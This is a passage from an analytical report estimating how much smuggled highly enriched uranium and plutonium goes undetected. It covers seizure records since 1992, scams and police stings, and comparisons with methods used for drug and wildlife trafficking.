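Harmless radiation alarms might provide a measure of enforcement effort at borders. Underwood describes a study of wildlife smuggling that measured enforcement by seizures of all species and, for the United States, the number of containers inspected. The 7,294 Russian detections that were not offences could serve as a similar measure, because they depend on how much cargo passes through detectors and hardly at all on how many people are selling stolen uranium. If offences doubled from 17 to 34 while harmless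 alarms stayed level, it would be reasonable to guess that smuggling had increased, but if both doubled, an increase in detectors would be a better guess. This only measures effort at the border, however. Intelligence operations produced most of the uranium and plutonium seizures on Zaitseva's southern list, and intelligence services are unlikely to publish how many hours they spend on nuclear smuggling.

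The law enforcement ratio would be much harder to calculate, because it requires knowing which countries a shipment passed through. In 14 of the 15 southern seizures, even the country of origin was unconfirmed. A rough estimate is possible only for Russia. Russian authorities made six of the 18 HEU and plutonium seizures on Zaitseva and Steinhäusler's list, and the material seized abroad is all suspected to be Russian, which gives a ratio of 0.33. But the model requires a value for every year, and Russia's would be 0 in 1999, 1 in 2000 and 0 in 2003, each based on one case. Most of the other years after 1995 had no cases, so the ratio would be undefined.

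The shortage of cases is the bigger obstacle. The ivory data contain about 11 seizures per country per year. The ITDB has 359 incidents of probable trafficking or malicious use (Group I) over 33 years, or about one every 13 years for each of the 145 states that now take part. Underwood and colleagues excluded any country involved in fewer than 30 ivory seizures over the 16 years, unless those seizures totaled at least 300 kg. Even Russia would fall short of both thresholds based on the 18 HEU and plutonium cases.

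The Group I counts for 2023 to 2025 were 6, 3 and 6. With so few cases, chance alone can produce what looks like a trend. If incidents were independent and the underlying rate stayed at 5 a year, about 27 percent of years would have 3 or fewer incidents and 38 percent would have 6 or more.

Even a large change in smuggling would take years to detect. Suppose that smuggling halves, so that the average number of recorded cases falls from 6 a year to 3, and an analyst compares *n* years before the change with *n* years after it. The expected difference is 3*n* cases, with a standard deviation of √(6*n* + 3*n*) = 3√*n*. The expected difference is therefore √*n* standard deviations, which reaches the conventional threshold of two only after four years on each side. Even then, about half of such comparisons would fall short by chance. The calculation also assumes that enforcement and reporting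 stayed the same for all eight years, and the analyst doesn't know whether they did.

Using all 4,626 ITDB incidents would give a much larger sample, but few of them are probable trafficking. Adding press reports would help less than it might seem because, according to Underwood, media coverage rises and falls with public interest and there is no clear way to adjust for that.

The delay between theft and seizure is another problem. The ivory in one shipment seized in Togo was 22 months old on average, and some of the HEU seized in 2000 may have been stolen five years earlier. A yearly model would count such material in the year it was seized, when security at the facility it came from might already have improved.

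According to World Trade Scanner's *CITES Urges Countries to Report All Ivory Seizures for 2025*, CITES has recently asked countries with no seizures to report "no seizures" explicitly to ETIS, so that analysts can tell a year without seizures from a missing report. The IAEA could easily ask the same of the 111 states that reported no incidents in 2025.

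## Seizures of weapon-usable uranium and plutonium, 1992 to 2011

Authorities seized HEU or plutonium about 20 times between 1992 and 2011, and most of these cases have enough public information to compare how they began. The table gives the 21 cases on Stanev and Fetter's list. Most of the weights and confirmations come from a list of 19 cases that Zaitseva gave to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom. Much of the last column comes from a 2002 GAO report, which Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* reproduces.

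| Date | Place | Material | Grams | State confirmed it to the IAEA? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 1992 | Podolsk, Russia | HEU (90%) | 1,500 | No | Arrest over stolen equipment |
| May 1993 | Vilnius, Lithuania | HEU (50%) | 150 | Probably | Investigation of smuggled beryllium |
| Jul 1993 | Andreeva Guba, Russia | HEU (36%) | 1,800 | No | Officers noticed missing fuel |
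| Nov 1993 | Polyarny, Russia | HEU (20%) | 4,500 | No | Police investigation |
| Mar 1994 | St Petersburg, Russia | HEU (90%) | 2,972 | Yes | Police investigation |
| May 1994 | Tengen, Germany | Plutonium | 6.2 | Yes | Police investigation |
| Jun 1994 | Landshut, Germany | HEU (87.7%) | 0.8 | Yes | Undercover operation |
| Jul 1994 | Munich, Germany | Plutonium | 0.24 | Yes | Police investigation |
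| Aug 1994 | Munich airport, Germany | Plutonium | 363 | Yes | Undercover buyers |
| Dec 1994 | Prague, Czech Republic | HEU (87.7%) | 2,730 | Yes | Anonymous tip |
| Jun 1995 | Moscow, Russia | HEU (21%) | 1,700 | Yes | Security service heard of a seller |
| Jun 1995 | Prague, Czech Republic | HEU (87.7%) | 0.4 | Yes | Police investigation |
| Jun 1995 | Ceske Budejovice, Czech Republic | HEU (87.7%) | 16.9 | Yes | Police investigation |
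| May 1999 | Rousse, Bulgaria | HEU (about 72%) | 10 | Yes | Suspicious border guard |
| 2000 | Elektrostal, Russia | HEU (21%) | 3,700 | No | Unclear |
| Dec 2000 | Karlsruhe, Germany | Plutonium | 0.001 | Probably | Contamination test |
| Jul 2001 | Paris, France | HEU (72.6%) | 0.5 | Yes | Tip |
| Jun 2003 | Sadakhlo, Georgia | HEU (89%) | 170 | Yes | Radiation alarm at a border |
| Feb 2006 | Tbilisi, Georgia | HEU (89%) | 79.5 | Yes | Undercover buyer |
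| Mar 2010 | Tbilisi, Georgia | HEU (89%) | 18 | Yes | Unclear |
| Jun 2011 | Chisinau, Moldova | HEU (72.7%) | 4 | Yes | Undercover buyer |

Sources disagree about some of these details. Zaitseva's list gives 0.5 g for the Paris seizure, but the article that prints the list gives 5 g, as did GAO in 2002. Smith's 2021 review of published laboratory work, in *Case Studies of a Nuclear Forensics Examination*, gives 0.468 g, so the lower figure is probably right. Smith and GAO both put the Rousse sample at 4 g, not 10 g. Stanev and Fetter date the Chisinau seizure to October 2009 and the last Tbilisi seizure to November 2011, but other accounts give June 2011 for Chisinau and March 2010 for Tbilisi. The Polyarny date is evidently the date of the theft rather than the seizure, because the thieves kept the fuel for several months before their arrest.

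These conflicts hardly affect the total of 19.7 kg. The dates could matter more, since some statistical methods depend on the year of each seizure.

### Why the lists differ in length

The ITDB recorded 15 incidents of unauthorised possession of HEU or plutonium from 1993 to 2012. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler count 19 because they include the four kilogram-scale cases that Russia never confirmed. The 18 cases in the previous two sections are these 19 without Paris. Stanev and Fetter add two more. In Vilnius, police found HEU on smuggled beryllium, a metal used in X-ray tubes and nuclear weapons. In Karlsruhe, a worker removed contaminated items from a closed reprocessing plant, with at most a milligram of plutonium on them.

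The IAEA counted 17 cases at the end of 2001 and 18 at the end of 2004, after the Sadakhlo case. By 2012 states had confirmed three more seizures, but the count had fallen to 15. Reclassification may explain the drop. GAO lists 20 cases up to 2001, and removing the three that Russia did not confirm leaves 17, the same as the IAEA's count. Six of those 17 are absent from Zaitseva and Steinhäusler's list: Vilnius, Karlsruhe, two cases in Georgia, one in Kyrgyzstan and one in Greece. If the IAEA reclassified these six, its count would be 18 plus three minus six, or 15.

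Five of the six involved little material. The exception is 0.9 kg of uranium fuel pellets, reportedly enriched to 30 percent, that Georgian police seized in Batumi in April 2000. The DSTO counts only three HEU cases in Georgia, the three in the table, so it may class the Batumi pellets as low-enriched.

The choice of which cases to believe matters even more. The DSTO records 15 HEU cases in Russia from 1992 to 2012, but only six are on the list of highly credible cases.

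### What started each case

| Start of the case | Cases | Grams |
|---|---|---|
| Tip or intelligence about a seller | 3 | 4,430 |
| Undercover buyer or operation | 4 | 448 |
| Police investigating another crime | 2 | 1,650 |
| Officers noticed missing material | 1 | 1,800 |
| Suspicious border guard | 1 | 10 |
| Radiation alarm or contamination test | 2 | 170 |
| Police investigation, details unclear | 6 | 7,496 |
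| Unclear | 2 | 3,718 |

Of the 13 cases with a known start, seven began with information about a seller or an undercover operation. These categories overlap because police who pose as buyers have usually heard about the seller from someone. A larger set of cases shows the same pattern. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler counted 130 profit-motivated cases involving all kinds of radioactive material in the Black Sea region from 1991 to 2012. Police and intelligence services intercepted 118 of them, and border services only 12.

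The two border seizures in the table, at Rousse and Sadakhlo, account for 180 g, or less than 1 percent of the total weight. That is partly because 82 percent of the material never left Russia and so never reached a foreign border post. But border posts caught little of the rest either. Fourteen of the seizures took place outside Russia, excluding Karlsruhe, where the plutonium was local. If the material in those 14 cases came from Russia, as investigators suspect, it had crossed at least one border before anyone seized it. Even the material seized at Rousse had already crossed a border, because the driver was returning from Turkey, where he had failed to find a buyer.

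The 14 seizures don't show that border detectors are nearly worthless, because nine took place before 2000, when many border posts in the region had no radiation monitors. In Central Asia, border officers made 3 of 18 seizures of radioactive material in the 1990s and 26 of 63 later, after foreign assistance had begun to arrive. Detectors may also have deterred some smugglers, which a count of seizures can't measure.

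Detectors have a mixed record with HEU. An alarm led to the Sadakhlo seizure, although the guards may have had advance intelligence. The man police arrested in Tbilisi in 2006 had already passed radiation monitors on both sides of the Russian-Georgian border.

Record-keeping at the source seems to have contributed least to detecting thefts. The theft of naval reactor fuel by two sailors at Andreeva Guba was the only case that began because officers noticed that something was missing. In Podolsk an engineer took 1.5 kg of HEU over five months, and police found it only because they suspected him of stealing equipment.

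### The Rousse, Paris and Chisinau samples

Three of the smallest seizures have been among the most worrying. In 1999 a Bulgarian border guard grew suspicious of a driver, searched his car and found a document describing uranium, then the HEU. In 2001 French police had a tip that a man was looking for a buyer, and they used radiation detectors to find a sample in his van. In 2011 Moldovan police caught a group in Chisinau with the help of a buyer who was working with the police. In the IAEA's *HEU Seizure Highlights Moldova's Strong Work in Nuclear Security*, a police investigator recalls that the seller had also offered a free sample of plutonium.

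Smith brings together the laboratory results:

| | Rousse | Paris | Chisinau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4 g | 0.468 g | 4.4 g |
| Uranium-235 | 72.2% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Uranium-236 | 12.1% | 12.2% | 12.1% |
| Last purification | October 1993 (± 50 days) | November 1994 (± 100 days) | December 1992 (± 1 year) |

Uranium-236 is almost absent from nature but forms inside reactors, so these samples must contain uranium recovered from used fuel. The close match in two isotopes is strong evidence that the samples came from the same source, and their packaging was also very similar. US officials believe the material came from Mayak, a large Russian nuclear complex in the Urals.

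Laboratories calculate the purification dates from the ratio of protactinium-231 to uranium-235. Uranium-235 slowly decays into protactinium-231, which plants remove when they purify uranium. The protactinium then builds up again at a known rate, reaching about one atom per 100 million atoms of uranium-235 after ten years.

If the margins of error in the table are right, the plant purified the Rousse and Paris uranium at least seven months apart. The two seizures would then have come from different batches, and the Paris uranium could not have left the plant before the middle of 1994. Smith leaves open whether there was one theft or several.

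In all three cases, the people with the sample claimed to have more. The Paris seller offered 30 kg. A senior investigator said the Chisinau deal was for 10 kg, but Moldova's Supreme Court said it was for 1 kg. The Carnegie Endowment's *Investigators Suspect Crime Ring Was Trying to Sell Weapons-Grade Uranium* (2011) reports that Moldovan officials told the Associated Press that 1 kg was still in criminal hands. At this enrichment, 30 kg would contain about 22 kg of uranium-235, slightly less than the IAEA's significant quantity but possibly enough for a skilled bomb-maker. One kilogram would contain about 3 percent of a significant quantity.

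US intelligence agencies take the larger claims seriously. Five current or former officials told the Center for Public Integrity that the agencies agreed that thieves in Russia took a bomb's worth of HEU years ago and have been showing buyers genuine samples ever since. One official said the cache had been "in the wild since the mid-1990s" and was probably no longer in Russia. In its 2011 report on Russian nuclear security, the CIA also judged it highly unlikely that Russia had recovered all of its stolen material.

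The public evidence for such a large cache is thin. The three seizures total about 9 g, and sellers have an incentive to exaggerate. The material may instead have been stolen from a collection of production samples. Patrick Grant, a forensic scientist at Livermore, the American laboratory that analysed the Rousse uranium, wrote with colleagues that its container resembled those that Russian plants use to keep samples of production runs. He said that each plant might have dozens of these. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, could imagine a thief taking hundreds. Three hundred samples of 4.4 g would come to 1.3 kg, which is close to the lower Moldovan figure but far below 30 kg. Theft from a sample collection would also explain why the purification dates differ. The agencies may have secret evidence of something bigger, but a bigger cache isn't needed to explain the isotopes.

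Russia denies that there is any cache. Kirill Komarov, a senior official at the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, called the claim "a question out of spy plots" and said that no nuclear materials anywhere were out of control. Vladimir Rybachenkov, an adviser to the foreign ministry, dismissed the idea as "rumors and nothing more". A Russian institute that analysed part of the Rousse sample agreed with Livermore's measurements, but argued that any nuclear state with suitable facilities could have made the uranium.

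Komarov's assurance is hard to reconcile with an earlier statement by Yuri Vishnevsky, the head of Russia's nuclear regulator, who acknowledged losses of "grams of weapons-grade" material and kilograms of ordinary uranium (Digges 2002). Losses on that scale would be consistent with the theft of samples, but not of enough material for a bomb.

By 2015 prosecutors in Bulgaria, France and Moldova had charged seven people, whom officials regard as low-level members of one ring. Nobody had publicly identified the thief or whoever held the remaining stock. If there was a single ring, the authorities had seized material from it three times in 12 years without shutting it down.

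### The Czech, Bavarian and Georgian cases

In at least one other series of seizures, a tiny sample did come from a stock of kilograms. In June 1994 undercover police in Landshut, Bavaria, seized 0.8 g of HEU. That December, police in Prague seized 2.73 kg of the same enrichment, over 3,400 times as much. According to Atomic Archive, the sellers had hidden it in the Czech Republic for about six months while they looked for a buyer, so it probably arrived around the time of the Landshut arrests. Police found it only because of an anonymous tip. In June 1995 Czech police seized two more samples of matching uranium, so the December seizure had evidently not recovered everything.

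The three Georgian seizures also involved uranium of the same enrichment, similar packaging and some of the same people. Guards caught an Armenian man with the 2003 sample. He spent two years in prison, and in 2010 he supplied the HEU seized in Tbilisi. Either the authorities had missed part of his stock, or he could still reach his supplier.

These three series account for ten of the 21 seizures. If each series came from a single source, the 21 seizures came from at most 14 sources. The true number may be lower, because the St Petersburg, Moscow and Elektrostal cases (8.4 kg in total) all appear to involve the same fuel plant. Stanev and Fetter use links of this kind to estimate how much material is at large, as a later section explains.

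### Signs of missed transfers

Seven of the seizures were of more than 1 kg and make up 96 percent of the total weight, while ten were of less than 20 g. The last kilogram-scale seizure was in 2000, and the five seizures since then total 272 g. The IAEA suspects that some seized samples came from larger stocks. If so, those seizures are also evidence of thefts that succeeded and of stocks that police have not found.

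Old material also suggests that some transfers were missed. A plant purified the Chisinau uranium in about 1992, and police seized it 19 years later. Nobody has publicly explained where it was in between. It could have spent most of that time in one person's cellar, or a series of middlemen could have traded it without the authorities noticing.

Police usually catch nuclear smugglers while they are looking for a buyer, because that is when they have to approach strangers. The man arrested in Moscow in June 1995 had taken his HEU the year before, and the security service learned of him only because he tried to sell it. A thief working for a buyer from the start could skip this stage. So even if police catch most thieves who look for a buyer, they may catch a much smaller share of those who already have one.

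### The record since 2011

Stanev and Fetter's list runs to 2015 but has no seizures after 2011. The ITDB's count of probable trafficking incidents stood at 12 for HEU and 2 for plutonium at the end of 2016, according to the IAEA (2017). Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gives the same two figures three years later. (These counts exclude four incidents in which the intent was unclear.)

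HEU that nobody was trying to sell turned up in scrap metal as late as 2014. Smith describes contaminated steel at European recyclers on which some particles contained over 94 percent uranium-235, though the highest bulk measurement was 28 percent.

The main possible exception is a more recent case in which a trafficker offered US agents uranium and plutonium from Myanmar. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, points out that small amounts of plutonium are common in the nuclear industry and that stray particles of weapons-grade plutonium from past nuclear tests are almost everywhere. A trace of plutonium in a seller's sample therefore does not prove that a larger stock exists.

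The lack of seizures from 2012 to 2019 could be due to chance. Eight seizures occurred in the 13 years from 1999 to 2011, or about 0.62 a year. If seizures were independent and continued at that rate, the chance of none in the next eight years would be e⁻⁴·⁹, or 0.7 percent. But the eight seizures may have come from only four sources. If we count new sources instead of seizures, the expected number in eight years is about 2.5, and the chance of none is 8.5 percent, which is unlikely but not extraordinary.

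Better security is the most convincing explanation for a fall in new thefts, as it was for the lull of the 1990s. In the Black Sea region, profit-motivated cases involving nuclear material fell from 4.3 a year in the 1990s to 2 a year from 2000, while those involving other radioactive material rose from 2.1 to 3.7. If police had stopped looking, both would probably have fallen. Moldovan police continued to catch sellers after 2011, but the sellers seem to have had material less suited to weapons. They were caught with low-enriched uranium in 2014 and radioactive caesium in 2015.

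Better locks cannot explain what happened to HEU that had already been stolen. Its holders may have stopped trying to sell it because nobody wanted it. The Rousse courier found no customer in Turkey, and intelligence officials say they have seen only middlemen. But Moldovan investigators believed that a North African man tried to buy the Chisinau uranium before fleeing the country, so there may have been at least one genuine buyer.

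Reduced visibility is the hardest explanation to test. Russia never told the United States whether it had investigated the Chisinau case, and by 2015 the US nuclear security agency had moved all its Russia-related security spending to other purposes. A theft inside Russia could easily go unnoticed under these conditions, but this is less likely for sales in Georgia or Moldova, whose own police made the most recent seizures. Nuclear Engineering International reports that ITDB incidents involving nuclear material were still declining in data through the end of 2025, but the data depend on what states choose to report. The arrests in Chisinau may also have taught the remaining sellers to stop handing out samples. If they then found a buyer another way, the public record would probably look the same as if they had given up.

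## Scams, fake material and police stings in the records

Alongside real smuggling, the databases include scams in which the seller has no nuclear material and stings in which the buyer is a police officer. Both can distort estimates of the interception rate.

### How many cases are scams

The IAEA counts an offer to sell harmless material as a scam if the seller claims that the material is nuclear or otherwise radioactive. The best-known example is "red mercury", which swindlers have sold for decades as a secret ingredient of nuclear weapons. Nobody has shown that a substance with the advertised properties exists. Police who seize red mercury stop a fraud, but they don't keep anything useful from a bomb-maker.

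The best available figure for the share of scams comes from the IAEA (2024), whose fact sheet covers the 350 incidents of probable trafficking or malicious use (Group I) that states reported from 1993 to 2023. Almost 13 percent were scams or frauds, which is about 45 incidents. Only 13 of the 350 involved HEU and three involved plutonium, leaving out smoke detectors and similar sources. So Group I contains nearly three scams for every incident involving weapon-usable material. (The count of HEU and plutonium incidents was 14 in 2019. The IAEA may since have reclassified two older cases whose intent had been unclear.)

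The share of Group I incidents that are scams varies a lot from year to year. The IAEA (2023) reported that three of the five incidents in 2022 were scams and that attempted scams had been rising. A year later, its fact sheet described them as fairly constant. With five incidents in a year, a single scam is 20 percent of the total, so the annual shares are weak evidence for either description.

The true share is probably higher than 13 percent. States don't have to report scams to the IAEA, and police who find fake material may well treat the case as ordinary fraud. Victims also have good reason to keep quiet, because complaining would mean admitting they had tried to buy nuclear material.

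The 13 percent also leaves out real radioactive material that sellers pass off as something more valuable. Zaitseva (2007), in *Organized Crime, Terrorism and Nuclear Trafficking*, describes sellers who present the plutonium in smoke detectors as "weapons-grade" and low-enriched uranium as HEU. In December 2001, police near Moscow arrested six members of a criminal group who were trying to sell more than a kilogram of "weapons-grade" uranium. The uranium was reactor fuel enriched to 2.4 percent, according to Potter and Sokova. This was real trafficking in nuclear material, but the fuel would have brought a terrorist group little closer to a bomb than red mercury would have.

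Journalists often repeat these claims. Potter and Sokova's examples of false or greatly overstated accounts include front-page stories in 2001 about 1.7 kg of weapons-grade uranium in Georgia and other reports that year of 1 kg in Istanbul. Corrections rarely got coverage, and some of the errors ended up in scholarly books. Zaitseva (2010), in *Nuclear Trafficking*, says that only 26 of the DSTO's 50 cases involving HEU or plutonium were credible, so counting all 50 would have nearly doubled the number of cases.

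Officials may even have invented a few seizures. Potter and Sokova found no reports of prosecutions after the St Petersburg seizure of 1994, and some Russian analysts suspected that the government had made up or altered the case to have something to report to the IAEA. The seizure accounts for 15 percent of the 19.7 kg on Stanev and Fetter's list, and the main reason to believe it happened is that Russia confirmed it. Some Russian researchers had similar doubts about the 18.5 kg Chelyabinsk case, which the local security service announced two days before the annual holiday honouring Russia's secret services. They thought the service might have wanted to impress headquarters.

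### What stings catch

In a sting, an officer or informant poses as a buyer or seller. Zaitseva plotted the yearly number of profit-motivated cases in the DSTO alongside the number that police and intelligence agencies had disrupted, and the two curves almost coincided. The authorities had therefore disrupted nearly every known attempt to make money from radioactive material, but a sale that succeeded in secret would not appear on either curve.

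Zaitseva distinguishes reactive stings, which begin with a tip that someone is trying to sell, from proactive ones. In some proactive stings, undercover officers asked workers at nuclear plants to bring out material. She considers most stings reactive and the number of approaches to plant workers negligible. So most of the sellers police caught were probably already trying to sell before the police got involved.

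Even a genuine seller may have no real buyer. Smugglers who brought their goods to Europe in the early 1990s hoped to find a market, but Zaitseva says they seem to have found security services and journalists posing as buyers. Potter and Sokova likewise write that the buyers in most cases from 1992 to 1995 were undercover agents. Their table lists a sting in only three of the ten cases, so "most" may refer only to cases in which a buyer appeared.

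Suppose that 100 people have stolen material to sell, but only ten have a real buyer. Police posing as buyers catch 45 of the other 90, and ordinary detective work catches one of the ten. The overall interception rate is 46 percent, but the rate for sellers with a real buyer is only 10 percent. The 45 sellers who escape the police still have nobody to sell to. Researchers may learn a lot about sellers without real buyers from a record built largely on stings, but almost nothing about sellers who have them.

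### The Munich plutonium

In the summer of 1994, a Colombian man sold a sample of nuclear material to a German undercover agent. In August he brought more from Moscow to Munich on a Lufthansa flight. Potter and Sokova report that the authorities seized 560 g of mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides, containing 363 g of plutonium-239. They think the fuel probably came from Obninsk, a Russian nuclear research centre.

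German agents had created the demand for the seized plutonium, which was carried on a passenger plane. The seizure was seen as a success until attention turned to the agents' role, and many people thought that such operations were drawing nuclear material into Europe. The German parliament investigated the affair, including the role of the BND, the country's foreign intelligence service, and Germany then banned these operations in 1996. Zaitseva concludes that some of the German stings instigated the smuggling of weapon-usable material, and possibly its theft, and that they apparently served a local political agenda.

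The Munich shipment makes up 98 percent of the plutonium on Stanev and Fetter's list. Without it, known plutonium seizures over two decades total about 6 g. Any estimate of how much stolen plutonium is in circulation therefore depends heavily on whether this shipment would have existed without a police buyer.

The number of incidents in the DSTO fell by about half in 1996 and 1997, which Zaitseva and Steinhäusler attribute to the end of the German stings. That probably explains only part of the fall. The DSTO had about 100 cases in 1993, so halving means a loss of roughly 50 a year. Germany registered at least 75 incidents from 1991 to 1995, or about 15 a year. Even if every German case had disappeared, this would explain less than a third of the fall. The German share may have been larger at the peak in 1994, and police in neighbouring countries may have caught some couriers on their way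 to German buyers. But Russian nuclear sites were also getting better locks and alarms in these years, which may explain some of the fall.

Zaitseva suggests that some smugglers may have given up because they either feared arrest or realised that Europe might never have had a nuclear black market. If so, the stings first attracted sellers by creating the appearance of a market, then drove them away when the buyers turned out to be police. Other sellers may have continued undetected, which was one of Ewell's explanations for the lull after 1994.

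### The case for stings

The plutonium that the German agents bought was real. Somebody had taken 363 g of it out of a nuclear facility, and a terrorist with enough money might have been able to order it too. Zaitseva criticizes the operations but credits the seizures of 1994 and 1995 with exposing glaring weaknesses in the security of former Soviet material, which Russia and other governments then began to fix. I think this is the best argument for stings, and it holds even if the agents' order prompted the theft.

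Stings also seem to find sellers mainly in countries that already have them. From 2000 to 2009, the DSTO recorded 144 seizures and border detections in the United States and 125 in Russia. Zaitseva classes 41 of the Russian cases as attempts to sell on the black market, but only two of the American ones. If undercover buyers could easily create a nuclear market, one might expect more than two such cases in the United States, where agencies use stings so widely. The comparison is weak, though, because nobody has published how many nuclear stings either country attempted.

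Supporters also argue that stings deter sellers, who can never be sure that a buyer is genuine. That is plausible, but deterrence can lower the interception rate. In the earlier example of 100 sellers, suppose that fear of stings cuts the number without a buyer from 90 to 30. Police still catch half of that group, plus one of the ten sellers with a real customer. The rate falls from 46 percent to 40 percent (16 of 40), even though 60 fewer people are trying to sell stolen material.

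### Two recent cases

Takeshi Ebisawa, whom US authorities described as a leader in the yakuza, Japan's organised crime groups, offered US agents uranium and plutonium from Myanmar. Jiji Press' *Japanese Crime Group Exec Sentenced to 20 Years in U.S* (2026) reports that he allegedly proposed the deal to an undercover agent himself, asking for weapons such as surface-to-air missiles in exchange. The weapons were for armed groups in Myanmar, according to CBS News' *U.S. court convicts Japanese mafia leader*.

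A US laboratory found uranium, thorium and plutonium in the samples. The plutonium was weapons-grade, a term that describes the mix of isotopes and not the amount. The defendant pleaded guilty to six counts, and a judge in New York sentenced him to 20 years in prison in March 2026, according to DEA's *Foreign National Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison for Conspiring to Traffic* (2026). The sentence also covers drug trafficking, weapons and money laundering offences, so its length is a poor guide to how dangerous the nuclear offer was.

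If Ebisawa did propose the deal, the offer was his own, but the police supplied the buyer. It is unclear whether he would have found another. The case could reasonably count as one intercepted attempt in an interception rate based on the number of shipments, but it would add almost nothing to one based on weight.

In October 2026, Georgia's security service arrested a man and said he had planned to sell uranium-238 to a foreigner for $700,000. Reuters' *Georgia arrests man over attempted $700,000 uranium sale* (2026) describes a video in which officers use a radiation detector to test two small containers from the boot of his car. Uranium-238 is the most common isotope of uranium and ordinarily can't be used on its own to make a nuclear bomb. The price suggests that the man either misunderstood what he had or hoped the buyer would misunderstand it. Reuters does not say whether the foreigner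 was a real buyer.

Georgia also detained two people in February 2026 who, according to Reuters, tried to buy $3 million worth of uranium and another radioactive isotope. Would-be buyers are much rarer in the records than sellers, so the February case may be more informative than the October one if the two people were acting for someone who actually wanted the material.

### What happens to the interception rate

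Suppose that an intelligence agency learns of 200 offers of nuclear material in a year, and that police stop 40 of them. The apparent interception rate is 20 percent. Later investigation shows that the offers fall into three groups:

| | Offers | Stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 70 | 18 | 26% |
| Scams | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| Created by police | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| All | 200 | 40 | 20% |

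An analyst who removes the scams and police-created offers from the seizures but not from the attempts gets 18 out of 200, or 9 percent, which is half the uncorrected rate. Removing them from both gives 18 out of 70, or 26 percent, which is higher than the uncorrected rate.

The proper correction, removing a group from both counts, raises the rate if police stopped a smaller share of that group than of all offers, and lowers it if they stopped a larger share. Removing only the scams gives 28 out of 80, or 35 percent, while removing only the police-created offers gives 30 out of 190, or 16 percent. Police stop nearly every offer they create, because they are the customer, so removing those offers will almost always lower the rate. Removing scams could raise or lower it, since nobody knows how many swindlers get away with it.

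The real data allow only the careless correction, which removes scams from the interceptions but not from the attempts. If the 350 Group I incidents were all interceptions and represented 20 percent of attempts, there would have been 1,750 attempts. Removing the 45 or so scams this way would lower the rate to about 17 percent. To remove scams from the attempts as well, an analyst would need to know how many of the other 1,400 were scams, and people who bought fake material such as red mercury are unlikely to report it.

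## How undetected flows are estimated in drug, wildlife and human trafficking

Researchers who study other kinds of trafficking do not know the total flow either, but some can estimate it from evidence other than seizures. Drug researchers can ask users how much they take, and conservationists can estimate how many elephants poachers have killed.

### Drugs: measuring consumption

Most cocaine that gets past the police ends up with users. Researchers estimate how much those users take from surveys, treatment records and drug tests on people under arrest. The interception rate by weight is then:

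interception rate = weight seized ÷ (weight seized + weight consumed)

Stanev and Fetter did this for the United States, using consumption estimates by Kilmer and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They also collected rates for other illicit goods.

| Goods | Period | Share seized or recovered | Source of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin, US | 2000–2010 | 6–16% | Estimated consumption |
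| Methamphetamine, US | 2000–2010 | 8–21% | Estimated consumption |
| Marijuana, US | 2000–2010 | 21–35% | Estimated consumption |
| Cocaine, US | 2000–2010 | 24–43% | Estimated consumption |
| African elephant ivory | 2010–2012 | 4–19% | Modelled poaching |
| Guns bought for trafficking between the US and Mexico | 2010–2012 | 9–35% | Estimated purchases |
| Stolen fine art | Not given | 6–20% | A field guide for investigators |

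The ranges for cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine reflect uncertainty about only one input, the share of arrests of adult men that involve a positive drug test. For marijuana, the low consumption estimate takes survey answers at face value and the high one doubles them, since people may not admit to all their use. None of these ranges is a confidence interval. Kilmer and colleagues describe them as "plausible, but not extreme", so the true rates could lie outside them. Even so, the cocaine range is wide. If 24 percent was seized, users consumed about 3.2 kg for every kilogram seized, and if 43 percent was seized, they consumed about 1.3 kg.

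For the world, analysts can start from production instead. According to the newspaper Dawn, UNODC put cocaine production in 2023 at 3,708 tons and seizures at 2,275 tons, both records. Dividing seizures by production gives an interception rate of 61 percent by weight, far above the American range.

Much of that difference may come from purity. The production figure is for pure cocaine, while police weigh whatever mixture they find. *Network-based modeling of cocaine trafficking flows and displacement effects* (Peters, Oetker and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by multiplying each country's seizures by the wholesale purity of cocaine there. If purity averaged 70 percent worldwide, the seizures would contain about 1,590 tons of pure cocaine and the rate would fall to 43 percent. At 50 percent purity, the rate would be 31 percent.

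Double counting can also inflate the rate. UNODC's *Drug Trafficking and Cultivation* (2026) lists questionnaires that states fill in as a main source, and two countries that cooperate on a seizure may each report it. If a tenth of the reported weight were duplicates, the rate would fall from 43 to 39 percent. Missing reports lower the rate, because Peters and colleagues enter a zero when a country reports no cocaine seizures, although its police may have made some.

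The production figure is uncertain too. It rose by nearly 34 percent from 2022 to 2023, partly because UNODC updated its data on how much cocaine a field yields. An upward revision like this lowers the calculated interception rate even if police and traffickers have changed nothing.

Consumption provides a rough check on estimates of how much cocaine authorities stop. About 25 million people used cocaine in 2023. If authorities stopped 61 percent of production, about 1,430 tons were left, or 57 g of pure cocaine per user. If they stopped 43 percent, 85 g per user were left. A good independent measure of average use could show which estimate is closer. Traces of cocaine in city sewage might eventually provide one, but Peters and colleagues consider the coverage too limited and national totals too hard to derive from a few cities. They assume instead that users consume everything authorities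 don't seize.

That assumption leaves out storage. AsiaOne's *Global trade in cocaine, methamphetamine is booming, UN drug report shows* (2026) puts cocaine production at about 4,100 tons in 2024, roughly 400 tons more than the year before, while UN News (2026) still reports 25 million users. The extra cocaine could have gone into larger seizures, heavier use or storage.

Trends are easier to establish than levels because a consistent error in purity or reporting affects every year in the same way. UNODC concluded from 2021 data that seizures had grown faster than production and had contained supply to some extent. It estimated total supply as a range. According to ThePrint, the top of that range was higher in the mid-2000s than in 2021, even though production reached a record in 2021.

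Europe's figures also suggest a rising interception rate. UNRIC's *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine* (2026) reports that seizures in Western and Central Europe grew sevenfold between 2014 and 2023. If the share intercepted by weight had stayed constant, consumption there would also have grown sevenfold. Consumption rose sharply, but the number of users worldwide grew by only about half over roughly the same period, from 17 to 25 million. Some of the cocaine seized in Europe may have been bound for other regions, which weakens the comparison.

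Nobody can do the same for HEU, because it has no population of users to survey and a buyer who wants it for a weapon might keep it hidden for years.

### Ivory, guns and stolen art

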